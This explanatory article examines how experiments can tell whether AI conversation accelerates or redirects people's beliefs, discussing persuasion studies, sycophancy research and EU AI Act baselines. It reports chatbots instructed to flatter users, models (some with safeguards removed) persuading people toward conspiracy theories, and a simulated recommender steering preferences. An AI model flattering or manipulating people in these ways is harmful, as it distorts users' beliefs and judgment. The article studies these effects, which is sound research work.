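# Does AI Conversation Speed Up Learning or Redirect Belief? How Experiments Can Tell

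## What is the difference between speeding up a belief and redirecting it?

Experiments on AI persuasion leave little doubt that a chat of ten or fifteen minutes with a system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can change what people think about a government policy or a conspiracy theory. It is much less clear whether the AI speeds up a change of belief or redirects it, since the two look the same on the day of the chat. Someone who comes to favor a tax proposal after discussing it with an AI may have learned in a quarter of an hour what they would have worked out anyway over the next few months, which is *acceleration*. Or the conversation may have led them to a view they would never have reached without it, which is *redirection*.

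### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one design. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a large version of it in Britain. Participants read one of ten policy stances and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Other participants instead chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, a substitute activity called the *comparison condition*. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes nearly the same routine, in which participants answered three questions on a 0–100 scale, had a conversation with an AI or read a message written by one, and immediately answered the same three questions again.

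A computer randomly decided who got which conversation. In a large sample, random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything that came before the chat, including age, party, stubbornness, and what people were already going to read the following week. If the groups' ratings then differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation caused the difference. That average difference is the *treatment effect*.

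Comparing each person's second rating with their first is no substitute for a control group. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they found convincing and to rate their confidence that it was true. Some then discussed it with an AI that argued against it, and their average confidence fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. Others talked with an AI about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs, and their average confidence fell 1.4 points. The study kept only people who had started at 50 or above, and some of them had presumably given a higher rating than they usually would. When such people rate their confidence again, their average falls slightly whatever they did in between, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Subtracting the control group's drop from the other group's leaves a treatment effect of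 about 13 points.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that support for a policy rose by 12.6 points in their control group, but that group had talked with the same persuasive chatbot as everyone else, only without a label. The experiment tested disclosures, so its treatment effects are differences between disclosure conditions. For example, telling people that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion reduced the shift by almost 7 points. The 12.6 points are a before-and-after change, and the experiment had no group without persuasion to compare it with.

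Researchers report effects in *percentage points* or *standard deviations*. On a 0–100 scale, a move from 40 to 50 is ten percentage points. An average move of that size could mean that everyone moved by ten points or that one person in five moved by fifty, so it is not the percentage of people who changed their minds. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, and dividing an effect by it lets us compare effects across different scales. The 13-point effect on conspiracy beliefs comes to 0.88 standard deviations because the participants, all believers to start with, had similar starting views, with a standard deviation of only about 15 points. For Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, whose starting views on policy had a standard deviation of nearly 26 points, the same 13 points would be about half a standard deviation. An effect can therefore be larger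 in standard deviations simply because the sample was more uniform.

The two experiments also measured different things. Belief in a conspiracy theory is a *factual belief*, rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), and evidence can in principle settle whose rating is closer to the truth. Support for a policy is an *attitude*, rated from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and it depends on what a person values as well as what they believe. Two people who agree on every fact about a tax may still rate their support at 20 and 80. This makes it harder to say where someone "would have ended up" on a policy, because there is no correct rating to compare theirs with.

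### Two paths for one person

Take one person and start the clock at the conversation. Let *W*(*t*) be the view this person holds at time *t* with the conversation behind them, and *U*(*t*) the view they would hold at the same moment without it. Traced over time, *U* is the person's *unaided path*. The gap between the two is

*G*(*t*) = *W*(*t*) − *U*(*t*).

The person's *endpoint* is *E* = *U*(*T*), their unaided view at a date *T* late enough for that view to have settled. It depends on the baseline, which is what the person does instead of talking with the AI: carry on with ordinary life, do their own research, or deliberate with other people.

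With acceleration, *W* gets close to *E* before *U* does, and the gap between *W* and *U* closes by time *T* because *U* catches up. With redirection, *W*(*T*) differs from *E* and a gap remains. A third possibility is a *fading shift*, where the gap closes because *W* drops back to *U*. The person has returned to the old view, so the AI has neither sped up their belief change nor redirected it.

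Nobody can observe both *W* and *U* in the same person, because each person either had the conversation or did not. Random assignment lets the comparison group's average stand in for the average of *U*, as long as researchers keep measuring that group. A before-and-after comparison uses the person's starting view in place of *U*, which assumes that their view would not have changed without the conversation.

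The idea predates current chatbots. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared users' preferences under a recommender, the software that chooses what people see in a feed, with the "natural preference shifts" they would have gone through without its steering. In simulation, a recommender that learned to maximise long-run engagement drove users' preferences into one narrow region, while their natural path drifted the other way. This is a clear case of redirection. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could run each one down both paths and read off the preferences directly, neither of which is possible in experiments on people.

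### One chat and what may follow

Suppose a person's view of some policy is at 40. Without AI, they would give the policy no thought for two months, then start reading about it, and their view would reach 60 by the end of the sixth month. Instead, they talk with an AI today and move to 50. Here are three ways their view could change from there, compared with the path without AI.

| | Just after the chat | 1 month | 4 months | 6 months |
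|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided path | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Acceleration | 50 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Redirection | 50 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| Fading shift | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

The immediate effect is +10 in every case because the futures have not diverged yet. Measuring it with a better scale or a bigger sample would not help tell the cases apart.

A follow-up at one month identifies the fading shift but doesn't separate acceleration from redirection, since both have the person at 55. By six months redirection is clear, with a gap of 15 points, but acceleration and the fading shift look the same, at 60 against 60 in both. A researcher who measured only right after the chat and at six months would see a ten-point effect disappear, and could not tell whether the AI had saved this person at least two months or had made an impression that was gone within weeks. A measurement at four months tells them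 apart, because the accelerated person is then ten points ahead and the other is level. The measurements in between therefore matter, as do the actual positions of both groups, because a gap can shrink when either group moves.

Education researchers know this problem well from "fade-out", their term for a shrinking effect. Hulme, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements* that fade-out can arise because the treated children decline or because the others catch up. Their own data fit catching up somewhat better. The programme gave 20 weeks of extra language teaching to four- and five-year-olds with weak spoken language. These were the average scores on the main language test among the children whom schools tested again two years later:

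| | Before | After the programme | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught children | 28.1 | 47.4 | 57.0 |
| Comparison children | 28.8 | 43.7 | 55.9 |

The taught children gained nearly another 10 points, but their lead shrank from 3.7 points to 1.1 because the comparison children gained about 12. If Hulme and colleagues had published only the two leads, a reader might well have concluded that the taught children had forgotten what they had learned.

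The figures do not clearly show acceleration alone. The follow-up reached only 47% of the original children, and the test had 79 items on the first two occasions and 77 on the last, so the raw scores are not strictly comparable. Comparison schools knew which of their pupils were struggling and may have given them extra help, so their scores may not show how children progress unaided. When the researchers matched children on starting scores and other characteristics, they still found a lead of 1.9 points after two years, so some of the benefit may have been more than a head start.

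In the longest follow-up so far in AI persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed 2,782 of their participants five to ten months after the conversations, in most cases at about ten. Across the re-surveyed conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. For acceleration to explain that 11-point drop, people who had chatted about something neutral would have had to move an average of 11 points towards the stances the AI had argued for, all within a year. Opinion usually moves much more slowly than that, so a fading shift is the better guess, but the two measurements alone fit either account.

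### The endpoint may be where the person already stands

The person in the example would have thought about the policy eventually, but many people never would. Their unaided path stays flat at 40, so there is no future change for the chat to speed up. If the chat permanently moves them to 50, it has by definition redirected their belief, however sound its arguments were.

Sociologists disagree about how flat such paths are. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) contrasts studies that re-interview people over a short period, which tend to find that attitudes and values rarely change permanently after the formative years, with much longer studies, which find changes after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes part of the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change when they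 should ask how much. Telling a sped-up belief from a redirected one requires knowing how much. If the average unaided path on some issue moves by two points a year, then very little of a lasting ten-point effect can be acceleration towards the belief people would have reached in ordinary life.

The same change in belief can count as redirection against one baseline and acceleration against another. Suppose the same indifferent person would land at 60 after a weekend of reading good material on the policy. Against that informed endpoint, the move from 40 to 50 covers half the distance, and one may count it as acceleration. Carroll and colleagues met the same difficulty and described several baselines, including the user's initial preferences and the preferences of an idealised "omniscient" user who could look through all the content there is. Because no data on such a user could ever exist,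 they also described the preferences of someone to whom the system shows items at random. They acknowledged that the first baseline is weak, because a system designed around it would work against any change in people's preferences. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that no such baseline is intrinsically more correct than another and that each suits a different goal. That seems right, so the claim that "the AI redirected people" is incomplete until someone names the endpoint.

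### Averages can meet while individuals do not

An experiment estimates the average of *U* for a group, which can hide how the AI redirected individuals. Suppose one person has an unaided endpoint of 80 and another has one of 40, and both finish at 60 after talking with an AI. The treated average and the average unaided endpoint are both 60, so the AI appears to have only sped up their learning, even though it redirected each of them by 20 points.

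In that case a careful researcher would notice that the treated views were less spread out. But suppose the two people swap places, so that the one bound for 80 finishes at 40 and the one bound for 40 finishes at 80. The average and the spread both match those of the comparison group, yet each person finishes 40 points from their endpoint. Comparing overall distributions cannot detect this. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by comparing people who started with similar views or who support the same party, but people within any such subgroup could still swap places undetected.

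Real conversations move opinions in more than one direction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had Americans discuss policy proposals with an AI that was not instructed to persuade them, as part of a comparison with deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens debate an issue with the help of balanced briefings. Counting moves up and down alike, individual ratings on a 0–10 scale moved by an average of 0.94 points on US politics and 1.30 on AI policy, though some of that is surely people giving a slightly different answer the second time. The spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points, when it should have shrunk if everybody had been converging on a common answer. However, the growth did not differ significantly from that in the comparison group, who had chatted about travel.

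### Neither label is a verdict

Calling a change "acceleration" or "redirection" doesn't imply that it is good or bad, because the path a person would follow unaided can lead to a false belief. For example, suppose someone at 80 on a conspiracy theory spends every evening on forums devoted to it and is on the way to 95. An AI redirects this person if it uses accurate evidence to bring them down to 30 for good, and accelerates them if it agrees with everything they say and gets them to 95 by the weekend. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 23% of the believers who started above the midpoint ended below it after discussing their theory with the AI, compared with 1.5% of those who talked about something else. If some of those changes last, they are probably redirection, and few people would object to them.

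Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that influence on people's preferences is not bad in itself and cannot be avoided, because any system people use regularly will shape what they come to want. They would judge the influence by standards such as whether the person endorses the result on later reflection. Tappin similarly argues that a chatbot is not obviously doing harm if it gets voters to switch parties with accurate evidence and reasonable arguments.

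Acceleration can have consequences that remain after the unaided path catches up. If a referendum on the policy were held one month after the chat in the worked example, the accelerated person would be at 55 and vote in favour, whereas without the chat the same person would be at 40 and vote against. Five months later the person would be at 60 either way, but the vote would already have taken place. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, as Tappin describes it, bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive someone into "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. If the chat were manipulative and the harm condition were met, an accelerated vote would seem to fit that description as well as a redirected one.

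## What should the AI conversation be compared with?

The comparison group shows what would have happened without the AI, so researchers have to choose carefully what that group does. Tappin, who has co-written some of the research on persuasive chatbots, argues that this choice can change the size of an AI's measured effect and even its sign, just as a new drug can do better than a placebo but worse than the existing treatment. Tappin adds that for anyone who wants to know how chatbots are affecting people and society, the correct comparison is whatever people would otherwise have been doing.

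Tappin describes an experiment, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, in which participants spent 15 minutes talking with GPT-3, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the two groups that talked, and did not fall in the other two. So talking with GPT-3 reduced loneliness compared with watching YouTube, but not compared with talking to a stranger.

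### A flattering chatbot and a disapproving one

Tappin's main example is a study of *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight turns. Half talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and half to a version instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Afterwards, on seven-point scales, the flattered group rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

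Cheng and colleagues concluded that sycophancy is harmful. Tappin objects that the experiment shows harm only relative to an AI that condemns the user, which people would be unlikely to turn to otherwise. They might instead talk to a spouse or a friend, who would probably be kinder than the disapproving chatbot and could even flatter them more than the sycophantic one. The same objection applies to the study's finding that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Those humans were mostly Reddit commenters and advice columnists, who don't know the users personally. Cheng and colleagues checked part of this result against the judgments of paid online workers, who were also strangers to the users.

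The experiment also cannot show which chatbot moved people's self-ratings away from what they would have been without a chat, because participants rated themselves only afterward. The published percentages imply average ratings of about 5.2 in the flattered group and 4.2 in the other. If people started at an average of 5.2, the flattering chatbot had no effect on the average and the disapproving one lowered it. If they started at 4.2, the flattering chatbot produced the whole difference.

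Cheng and colleagues have a reasonable defence of their flattering condition. GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations without special instructions, both endorsed users' actions at rates close to those of the flattering version. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval, so a neutral chatbot is hard to build.

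In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. The disapproving reply in these experiments matched a human consensus, which makes it a fairer comparison. The effects on feeling in the right were also larger, at 2.04 and 1.53 points. In the live chats, no such consensus supported the disapproving reply. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), explains that the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts in which either side could have a good case.

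The researchers also suggest that flattery may leave people "worse off than if they had not sought advice at all". That may be true, but the three experiments can't show it because none had a group that went without advice. In remarks published by Stanford University (2026), Cheng worried that AI makes it easy to avoid the friction with other people that can be good for a relationship. Cheng seems to picture the alternative to a chatbot as somebody who pushes back, while Tappin pictures a sympathetic spouse. Both kinds of confidant exist, and nobody has measured how often a chatbot replaces each.

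A developer deciding how much a chatbot should flatter users is right to compare two versions of the chatbot, but the second version should be one that someone might release.

### What each comparison measures

| What the comparison group does | What a difference from the AI group measures | Whose unaided path it can stand in for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Discussing the topic, plus the experience of talking with an AI | Someone who would have ignored the topic |
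| Chats with an AI about something else | Discussing the topic | Someone who would have ignored the topic |
| Reads a fixed text making the same case | What the back-and-forth adds | Someone who would have read a leaflet or a post |
| Searches the web for the same length of time | What the AI adds to, or takes from, a person's own research | Someone who would have looked it up |
| Reads material written by experts | How close the AI brings people to a well-informed view | Someone who would have gone to a good source |
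| Talks with a person they know | What changes when an AI replaces a confidant | Someone who would have asked a friend |

An unrelated AI chat is usually a better comparison than no activity. It gives both groups the same time chatting and the same novelty, so any difference in their views must come from what they discussed. Giving the comparison group no activity can also affect its results. Tappin cites a four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot for mental health treatment, in which the comparison group sat on a waiting list. Critics objected that being told to wait for treatment may make symptoms worse, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it was.

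Comparing the conversation with a fixed text gives a much smaller effect, because the comparison group also reads the arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 10 points in total, but only 2.9 points more than a message GPT-4o had written.

In political campaigns, the right comparison depends on what the campaign, as well as the voter, would have done without the chatbot. The campaign might have sent a canvasser, bought a video ad or not reached the voter at all. Tappin points out that far fewer people will sit through a five- or ten-minute political chat with an AI than a 30-second ad. A chatbot could therefore be more persuasive per person than an ad and still change fewer minds overall.

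### Chatbots against web search

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, compared chatbots with internet search, which many people would otherwise use. They first surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, which the researchers estimated was up to 13% of eligible voters. The figure depends on the question asked, since only 9% picked chatbots from a list of sources they had used to follow politics.

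For the experiment, 1,147 other UK residents rated their agreement with 16 statements on a seven-point scale. The statements covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Half were true, taken from reports by think tanks of various political leanings, and half were false. Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral for their research, and others used a search engine without AI features. The two topics a person did not research served as a second control, because they showed how far ratings drift when people answer the same questions twice.

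Research raised belief in true statements relative to false ones by 0.26 on the statistical model's log-odds scale (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The benefit was almost the same with a chatbot as with a search engine, with an estimated difference of 0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.13).

Luettgau and colleagues decided beforehand to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. Showing that the two methods were equivalent would require the whole interval for the difference to fall within that range, but the interval extends well beyond it on both sides. At the interval's ends, the chatbot's benefit would be smaller than the search engine's by about a third of the average benefit, or larger by half. The experiment found no sign of a difference, but the data don't establish the claim that chatbots inform people "to the same extent" as search.

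The experiment also measured political attitudes. Doing research made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by 0.23 on the same scale, and the chatbot and the search engine hardly differed (0.02, interval −0.12 to 0.16). If the researchers had compared chatbot users only with people who did no research, the AI would have appeared to push voters to the left, which a critic could have called redirection. But people who searched for themselves moved about as far in the same direction, so the AI users ended up roughly where their own research would have taken them. The two tools may share a slant, which this design could not detect. Neither method clearly changed trust in institutions or political extremism.

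In further trials with 1,711 people, the researchers compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed to flatter or persuade, and found no difference in what people learned (0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the persuasive version argued for a side chosen at random, so its pushes towards the truth and away from it could largely have cancelled out in the average.

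Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, had earlier found a similar pattern in the United States. In two nationally representative experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, people either used ChatGPT, used Google or got no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than Google users. Readers could therefore conclude that AI informs the public or that it makes no difference, depending on which comparison they looked at.

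### When time saved is evidence of acceleration

Participants in Luettgau and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 17.9 minutes researching with a chatbot and 19.8 minutes with a search engine. This two-minute difference is more directly relevant to acceleration than the accuracy results are.

If chatbot users and searchers end up equally accurate but the searchers took longer, the chatbot sped up learning. If they are equally accurate after equal time, the chatbot replaced one way of learning with another that is just as fast. If the chatbot users are more accurate after equal time, the result is ambiguous, because the searchers might catch up given another ten minutes, or might never catch up.

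The two-minute difference doesn't prove that AI conversation speeds up learning, partly because the two groups may not have been equally accurate. Participants also chose when to stop, and the researchers tested them only at the end. The searchers might have known just as much after 18 minutes and learned nothing in the last two. A better experiment would randomly assign participants in both groups to stop and take the test after 5, 10, 20 or 40 minutes, then compare how long each group takes to reach a given score.

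Even a firm result would apply only to a short session of research. It would not show that AI brings forward a change of view that would otherwise take months. The UK AI Security Institute, where most of the study's authors work, summarizes the study in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, which leaves long-term effects to future research.

### Chatbots against expert sources

An experiment can compare AI conversation with web search, which people already use, or with expert material, which is closer to what they ought to use. Chatbots compare less favorably with expert material.

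In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher kept the content the same and changed only how people reached it. They gave 1,463 California voters either the state's official guide to a 2024 ballot measure or a chatbot that drew its answers from that guide. When participants could consult their source while answering, the chatbot group did 18% better on in-depth questions and answered them in 10% less time. The chatbot group did no better on basic questions, whose answers were near the top of the guide, and if anything took longer to answer them.

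A week later, participants took a similar quiz without the guide or the chatbot, and the two groups' average scores did not differ. The first quiz tested how well people could find an answer and the second tested what they remembered, so the chatbot group may never have known more than the guide group. Both groups could also keep using their source during the week. The result therefore does not establish that the chatbot sped up learning and the guide readers later caught up. The chatbot had no clear effect on how people said they voted, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

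Results are mixed for chatbots that draw on their own knowledge. Tappin describes a 2026 review of experiments that compared such chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, with scientific information from bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the World Health Organization. The chatbot left people with equally or more accurate beliefs in some experiments and less accurate beliefs in others. In another study Tappin cites, fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 did less to help people tell true headlines from false ones than fact-checks designed by human researchers. These models are now very old, and Tappin knew of no similar experiments on more advanced ones, so we can infer little from these results about how today's chatbots would fare.

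People may end up with less accurate beliefs after talking to a chatbot than after reading an expert source, either because they learned only part of what the expert text would have taught them or because they picked up a new false belief. Only the second is redirection, but the average accuracy score can be the same in both cases, so a lower score than the expert source's is not enough to show it.

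### What is the chatbot replacing?

People who use the same chatbot would otherwise have done different things, so no single comparison gives its effect on all of them. Let *p*ₖ be the share of users who would otherwise have chosen alternative *k*. Let *A*ₖ be the average score those people get with the chatbot, and *C*ₖ the average they would get with their alternative. The average effect of the chatbot on its users is then

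Σ *p*ₖ (*A*ₖ − *C*ₖ).

In an invented example, chatbot users score 60 on a quiz, people who look nothing up score 50, searchers score 60 and readers of an expert guide score 65. If 40% of the chatbot's users would otherwise have looked nothing up, 50% would have searched and 10% would have read the guide, the chatbot raises their average by 3.5 points. If all of them would have read the guide, the same chatbot lowers their average by 5 points, even though they still score 60.

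Researchers know much more about how well each alternative to an AI conversation performs than about how often people would have used it. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of people's conversations with AI, suggests that political requests to chatbots might otherwise have gone to search engines, government websites, other people or nowhere, but it doesn't estimate the share for each. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of a human for "serious conversations", which at least suggests that friends and family should be counted among the alternatives. In Ash and colleagues' sample, only 54% of those who had received the official voter guide usually or always read it, so for many of the others the guide was probably not the realistic alternative to the chatbot.

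Tappin recommends borrowing methods from research on social media, such as asking people to give up a service for a while and seeing what they do instead, or having them keep diaries. Each method has gaps. For instance, browsing records don't show what people do offline, and people misremember their own habits.

Conversation with someone the user knows is particularly hard to study in an experiment. Researchers can ask participants to call a friend, but they cannot control what the friend says, and the friend may make mistakes that a quiz is not designed to detect. Organised deliberation is easier to control, but few people would spend a weekend doing it unless they were asked to.

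The alternatives are also changing as AI spreads. Most search engines now show AI-written summaries, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge, so their AI-free search group reflects a way of searching that is disappearing. Tappin imagines that the friend someone would once have called may also be busy with a chatbot. Researchers can still test what people would think without any AI, but fewer and fewer people would be without it outside the experiment.

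### What "otherwise" means in EU law

Lawyers face the same problem with Article 5(1)(a), the AI Act's ban on manipulation, which depends on what people would "otherwise" have decided. The ban covers only subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Tappin found no definition of "otherwise" in the Act or in the Commission's guidelines on it.

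*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* implies two different baselines. Its discussion of manipulation refers to decisions people would normally not have made without the manipulative techniques, which suggests a comparison with the same AI behaving honestly. Its discussion of deception refers to behaviour that would not have happened without "the interaction with the AI system" or the deceptive content. The reference to interaction suggests a comparison with no AI conversation at all.

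Suppose a chatbot lies about a risky investment and a customer buys it. If an honest version of the chatbot would also have talked the customer into buying, the lie made no difference by the first standard, but the conversation did by the second. If a salesman would have sold the customer the same investment anyway, the lie may have made a difference by the first standard even though the conversation made none by the second. An experiment for the first standard would compare the chatbot with an honest version, and one for the second would compare its customers with a group that never discussed the investment with an AI.

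Regulators may not have to establish what a particular person would have done. The Commission suggests that they could draw on EU consumer law. Under that law, a practice can be unlawful if it is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, even without proof that it changed anyone's behaviour. Average effects from randomised experiments would then be more useful as evidence, but someone would still have to choose the comparison group.

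Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly.

Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025, but Tappin knew of no major enforcement case by the middle of 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules came in October 2026 and concerned incidents at AI laboratories. So it seems that no regulator or court has yet had to decide what "otherwise" means. Newer bans in Article 5 don't raise the question. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that since 2 December 2026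 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Applying that ban doesn't require anyone to work out what the victim would otherwise have decided.

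## What does it show if an AI can push people either way?

It is hard to establish what people would have done without AI, and a *two-sided design* partly avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to an AI that argues for a claim or to one that argues against it, then compare the two groups with each other, so neither group has to represent people without AI.

### One set of endpoints, two directions

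Suppose participants are unsure about a claim and rate their belief in it at 50 out of 100 on average. Random assignment gives the two groups roughly the same mix of endpoints, meaning similar shares of people who would have come to accept the claim unaided, rejected it, or stayed unsure. This is true whichever baseline defines the endpoints, even though nobody knows what the endpoints are.

Now suppose the AI arguing for the claim raises its group's average to 60, and the AI arguing against it lowers the other group's average to 40. The average endpoint is the same for both groups. If it is above 50, the AI arguing against the claim has moved its group's average away from the endpoint. If it is below 50, the AI arguing for the claim has, and if it is exactly 50, both AIs have. In every case at least one AI has moved its group's average away from the endpoint, which an experiment with only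 one of the two AIs would not have shown.

The same reasoning applies to a single person. If one AI would raise someone's belief and the other would lower it, at least one of the two conversations would move that person away from their endpoint.

A group's average, however, can move in either direction even if each person only moves towards their own endpoint. Suppose half the participants are heading for 100 and half for 0. The AI arguing for the claim might raise the first half by 20 points each and leave the others unmoved, while the AI arguing against it might lower only the second half by 20 points each. The averages would still be 60 and 40, and they can't rule out this explanation because they don't show which people moved.

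One way to close the loophole is to show that the same kinds of people respond to both AIs. Another is to wait until a date *T*, when views have settled, and then compare the groups. If both AIs only speed people up, everyone has reached their endpoint by then and the two averages are equal again. A gap that remains at *T* therefore can't come from acceleration alone.

The size of that gap even gives a minimum amount of redirection. Let *W*₊ be a person's view at *T* after talking with the AI that argued for the claim, *W*₋ their view at *T* after talking with the other one, and *E* their endpoint. Then

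|*W*₊ − *E*| + |*W*₋ − *E*| ≥ *W*₊ − *W*₋,

because going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Averaged over everyone, this means that the two groups' average distances from their endpoints add up to at least the gap between the groups. If the groups are still 6 points apart at *T*, people in at least one of them are on average 3 or more points from where they would have ended up. The inequality doesn't reveal which group that is. It also gives no help if the gap has closed, since a closed gap fits a fading shift as well as it fits acceleration.

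A two-sided experiment shows what an AI can do to people's beliefs when it is instructed to take a side. Without such instructions, an AI that can push people either way might not push them at all, or might always push them the same way.

### Conspiracy theories argued from both sides

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four two-sided experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it, and then rated their belief again. The researchers chose uncertain people because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. If one AI had argued with sceptics and the other with believers, a difference in results could have come from either the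 arguments or the people.

The first experiment tested 1,092 participants using a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Average belief in the theory started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it, a difference in size small enough to be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o and produced similar results, so its safeguards made little difference here. In the third, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and in the fourth they tested newer models.

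| AI | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 25 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 41 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 39 |

These are before-and-after changes, since there was no control group that talked about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues left it out because earlier experiments of the same kind had found almost no change in such groups. Any small drift would affect both groups equally and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other, so the gap in the last column is more reliable than the figures in the other two.

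The loophole can explain these gaps only if each AI moved just the people who were already heading its way. The researchers pooled all four experiments and used machine learning to sort participants by how movable their characteristics made them. Even in the least movable quarter, the estimated gap between the two groups was 17.5 points, and in the most movable quarter it was 39.1. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, and people who used it often moved less. Party, conservatism, religiosity, race and age were not reliably related to how far people moved. For the loophole to hold, two hidden types of people, each responsive to only one side of the argument, would have to be mixed together throughout the sample. Nothing rules that out, but it is a strained explanation, and it seems much more likely that many of these people would have moved whichever way the AI pushed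 them.

If an AI can push people either way, some participants moved away from their endpoints. Which ones depends on the baseline. Someone who has been vaguely unsure about a theory for years may well stay unsure, in which case both AIs moved them away from their endpoint. If the baseline is instead what a well-informed person would believe, the endpoint is presumably near 0 for most of the theories, because the researchers' automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of them as false. The AI arguing against the theory would then have been speeding people up, and the AI arguing for it would have been redirecting them.

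Participants could not have noticed this themselves. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI's arguments slightly stronger than the other group did (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale). They also reported learning more new information, and their trust in AI rose more. The two groups rated the AI about equally unbiased. A user's satisfaction with a conversation is therefore no evidence that it led them to a belief they would have reached anyway.

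The effects in the two directions were not fully symmetrical. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. So the AI made many people slightly more inclined to believe, and led a smaller number to largely give up the idea.

Arguing for and against the theory also had different effects on what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the chat and said how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After an AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by at most 8.8 points with any model, and none of those increases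 was statistically clear. People may have held their new belief in the conspiracy more tentatively than their 0–100 ratings suggest, or believed it but been embarrassed to say so.

GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly did not argue for the theories. When the researchers told it to promote one, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined to take part in another 15.6%. Belief in that group fell by 14.0 points. Both groups therefore moved the same way, so the two-sided argument does not apply. The change could still be redirection, since an AI that always pushes in one direction could be pushing people away from their endpoints, but showing this would require another kind of evidence.

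### Pushing people with accurate claims

The third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether AIs could still push people in both directions when instructed to use accurate and truthful arguments. The AI arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. The AI arguing for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9 in the second experiment.

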